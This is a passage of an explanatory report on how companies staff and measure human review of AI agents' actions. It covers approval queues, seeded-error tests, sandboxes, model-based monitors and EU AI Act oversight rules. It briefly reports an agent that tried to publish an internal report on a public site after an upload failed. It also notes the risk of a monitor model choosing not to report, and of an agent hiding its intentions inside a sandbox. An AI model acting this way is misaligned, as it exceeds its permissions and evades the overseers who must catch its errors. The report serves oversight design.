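Reviewers can also clear the backlog by spending less time on each request. If the 36 reviewers cut their time from three minutes to two, they could handle 1,080 requests an hour and would catch up in about 45 minutes. The backlog would then affect reviewers much as a quota would, even if the company hadn't set one. If reviewers have to write an explanation when they refuse a request, approving it is the quickest way to shorten the queue.

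No published experiment seems to have measured how a queue affects approvals of agent actions. The closest evidence is about people who approve their own agents' actions and get tired of stopping to do it. According to Trębacz and colleagues, some switch to a mode without enforced limits, some write rules that let whole classes of commands through, and some approve commands they don't fully understand. Inside OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python", which can run almost anything. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Users may have had good reasons for some of these rules, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness, but it does show how readily people remove a check that slows them down.

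A system also needs a rule for requests that no reviewer answers in time. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends passing the request to someone else or using a safe default, usually blocking the action. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the cloud provider Cloudflare, gives an example in which the system reminds the reviewer after four hours, alerts a manager after 24 and gives up after seven days. A shortage of reviewers delays work if the default is to block, but it lets dangerous actions through if the default is to approve, most often when reviewers are busiest.

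### How many planted errors does a test need?

A company can replace the assumed catch rate with a measured one by putting seeded errors in the reviewers' queue. The number needed for a given margin of error m is about

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / m²

Measuring a catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or 246 seeded errors. The 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual value for a 95% confidence interval. Halving the margin to two and a half points takes four times as many errors. A company that has no idea what the catch rate is should plan for 385 at the five-point margin, the number needed if the rate is 50%, which requires the largest sample.

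The team as a whole would see 246 seeded errors quickly. The 34 reviewers handle about 4,100 actions a day, so adding 5% more as seeded errors would reach 246 in about a day and a quarter. Measuring one reviewer takes much longer. A reviewer who checks 120 actions a day, six of them seeded errors, needs 41 working days to see 246, and the catch rate may change in that time.

The formula also assumes that each seeded error is a separate test. If a company plants the same ten commands repeatedly, it learns only how well reviewers catch those ten. To measure the catch rates for deletions and data leaks separately with the same precision, it would need about 246 seeded errors of each kind. To measure false alarms, somebody has to re-check the actions that reviewers stopped and identify which were sound. Estimating a 5% false alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 sound actions.

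Seeding is safer here than with drug orders, because a company can change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did. But seeding only the reviewers' queue doesn't measure the classifier, which lets through 11 dangerous actions that reviewers never see. The company has to send seeded errors to the classifier too.

### Before, afterwards or in advance?

Checking an action before it happens makes the agent wait, so it is most worthwhile when nobody can undo the harm. A programmer can restore a file after a bad edit, but can't take back an email to a customer. The table compares the main arrangements for the same million actions.

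| Arrangement | Reviewers needed | Harm that can be undone | Harm that can't be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action first | 926 at 20 seconds each | Mostly wasted effort | Useful only if people keep reading |
| Review only irreversible actions first | 67 at three minutes each | Not covered | Good fit, if the sorting is right |
| Check a random 1% afterwards | 83 at three minutes each | Finds common mistakes | Too late |
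| Set limits in advance | None for each action | May block useful work | Good fit for dangers someone foresaw |
| Approve whole plans | 278 at ten minutes each | Catches bad ideas early | Misses departures from the plan |

The estimate of 67 reviewers relies on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed 998,481 tool uses by agents and classed 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. A model made that judgement from limited information, and the share may differ elsewhere. At 0.8%, reviewers would have to check 8,000 of every million actions agents took each day.

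A weakness of sorting by reversibility is that whether harm can be reversed depends partly on how soon someone checks. For example, an edit that disables a login check is easy to undo, but the harm may not be if an intruder notices the edit first.

Checking a random sample of actions afterwards is a poor way to find rare dangerous ones. The classifier allows about 996,000 actions a day, of which 11 are dangerous. Checking 10,000 of them at random each day would take 83 people and find a dangerous action about once every nine days, even if the reviewers missed nothing. Random checks are better suited to estimating how often common mistakes occur.

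Human review is far more practical when a model chooses what people check. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI has a model read 99.9% of the work of its internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and sends more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that the system read tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about seven alerts a day, which one person could handle if each took half an hour.

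We can't work out the catch rate from the number of alerts, or from OpenAI's statement that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported. One commenter on OpenAI's post objected that a model asked to monitor itself might choose not to report what it finds. The reply was that OpenAI checks every session several times with different models, including older ones, and should keep doing so. A half-hour delay is short enough to restore a deleted branch of code, but too long to stop a password from leaking.

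Limits set in advance work the same way no matter how many actions agents take. The sandbox described in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* is one such limit. Another is the category of actions that Anthropic's classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such limits can stop only the dangers that someone anticipated. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent doesn't look.

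Users seem to check whole plans more closely than single commands. The table's estimate of 278 reviewers is based on each plan covering 100 actions and taking ten minutes to read. But many dangers appear only after the work has started. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, but a reviewer could not have caught it in the plan, because the agent improvised it after the upload failed.

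Experienced users seem to prefer watching an agent to approving each action. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) to about 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), so the rise doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. To interrupt an agent, someone also has to be watching at the right moment. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest ran for more than 45 minutes.

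### What the law and cloud providers require

The European Union's *AI Act* requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The requirement probably doesn't cover an agent that writes ordinary business software, although it could cover one that rejects job applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the main oversight rule, requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone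 acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this check for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, says only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

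Article 14 doesn't set a maximum number of decisions per day, a minimum time for each or a required catch rate. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. But it leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). A regulator could argue that someone with 20 seconds per decision lacks "necessary support" or can't oversee the system "effectively", but the law sets no numerical threshold for either.

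The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on suppliers and doesn't adequately address how design and working context cause automation bias. A reviewer who has to check 1,080 actions in a day may have no time to resist automation bias, even if they know about it.

The cloud providers' guides don't set a workload either, but they give more practical advice on managing it. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to "rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter checks to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It also recommends using fixed rules for the final decision on which actions are risky, because a hostile web page could cause a language model to classify a dangerous request as harmless. Cloudflare recommends asking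 for approval only when an action has meaningful consequences, and showing the reviewer exactly what the action will do.

Even this selective approach can require many reviewers. If a fifth of the million actions were low-risk changes, reviewing each one for 20 seconds would take 185 people, not counting those needed to review payments and deletions. AWS advises companies to look for signs of reviewer fatigue in their approval records and adjust which actions need approval. However, its guide doesn't mention seeded errors, and companies can't calculate a catch rate from approval records alone.
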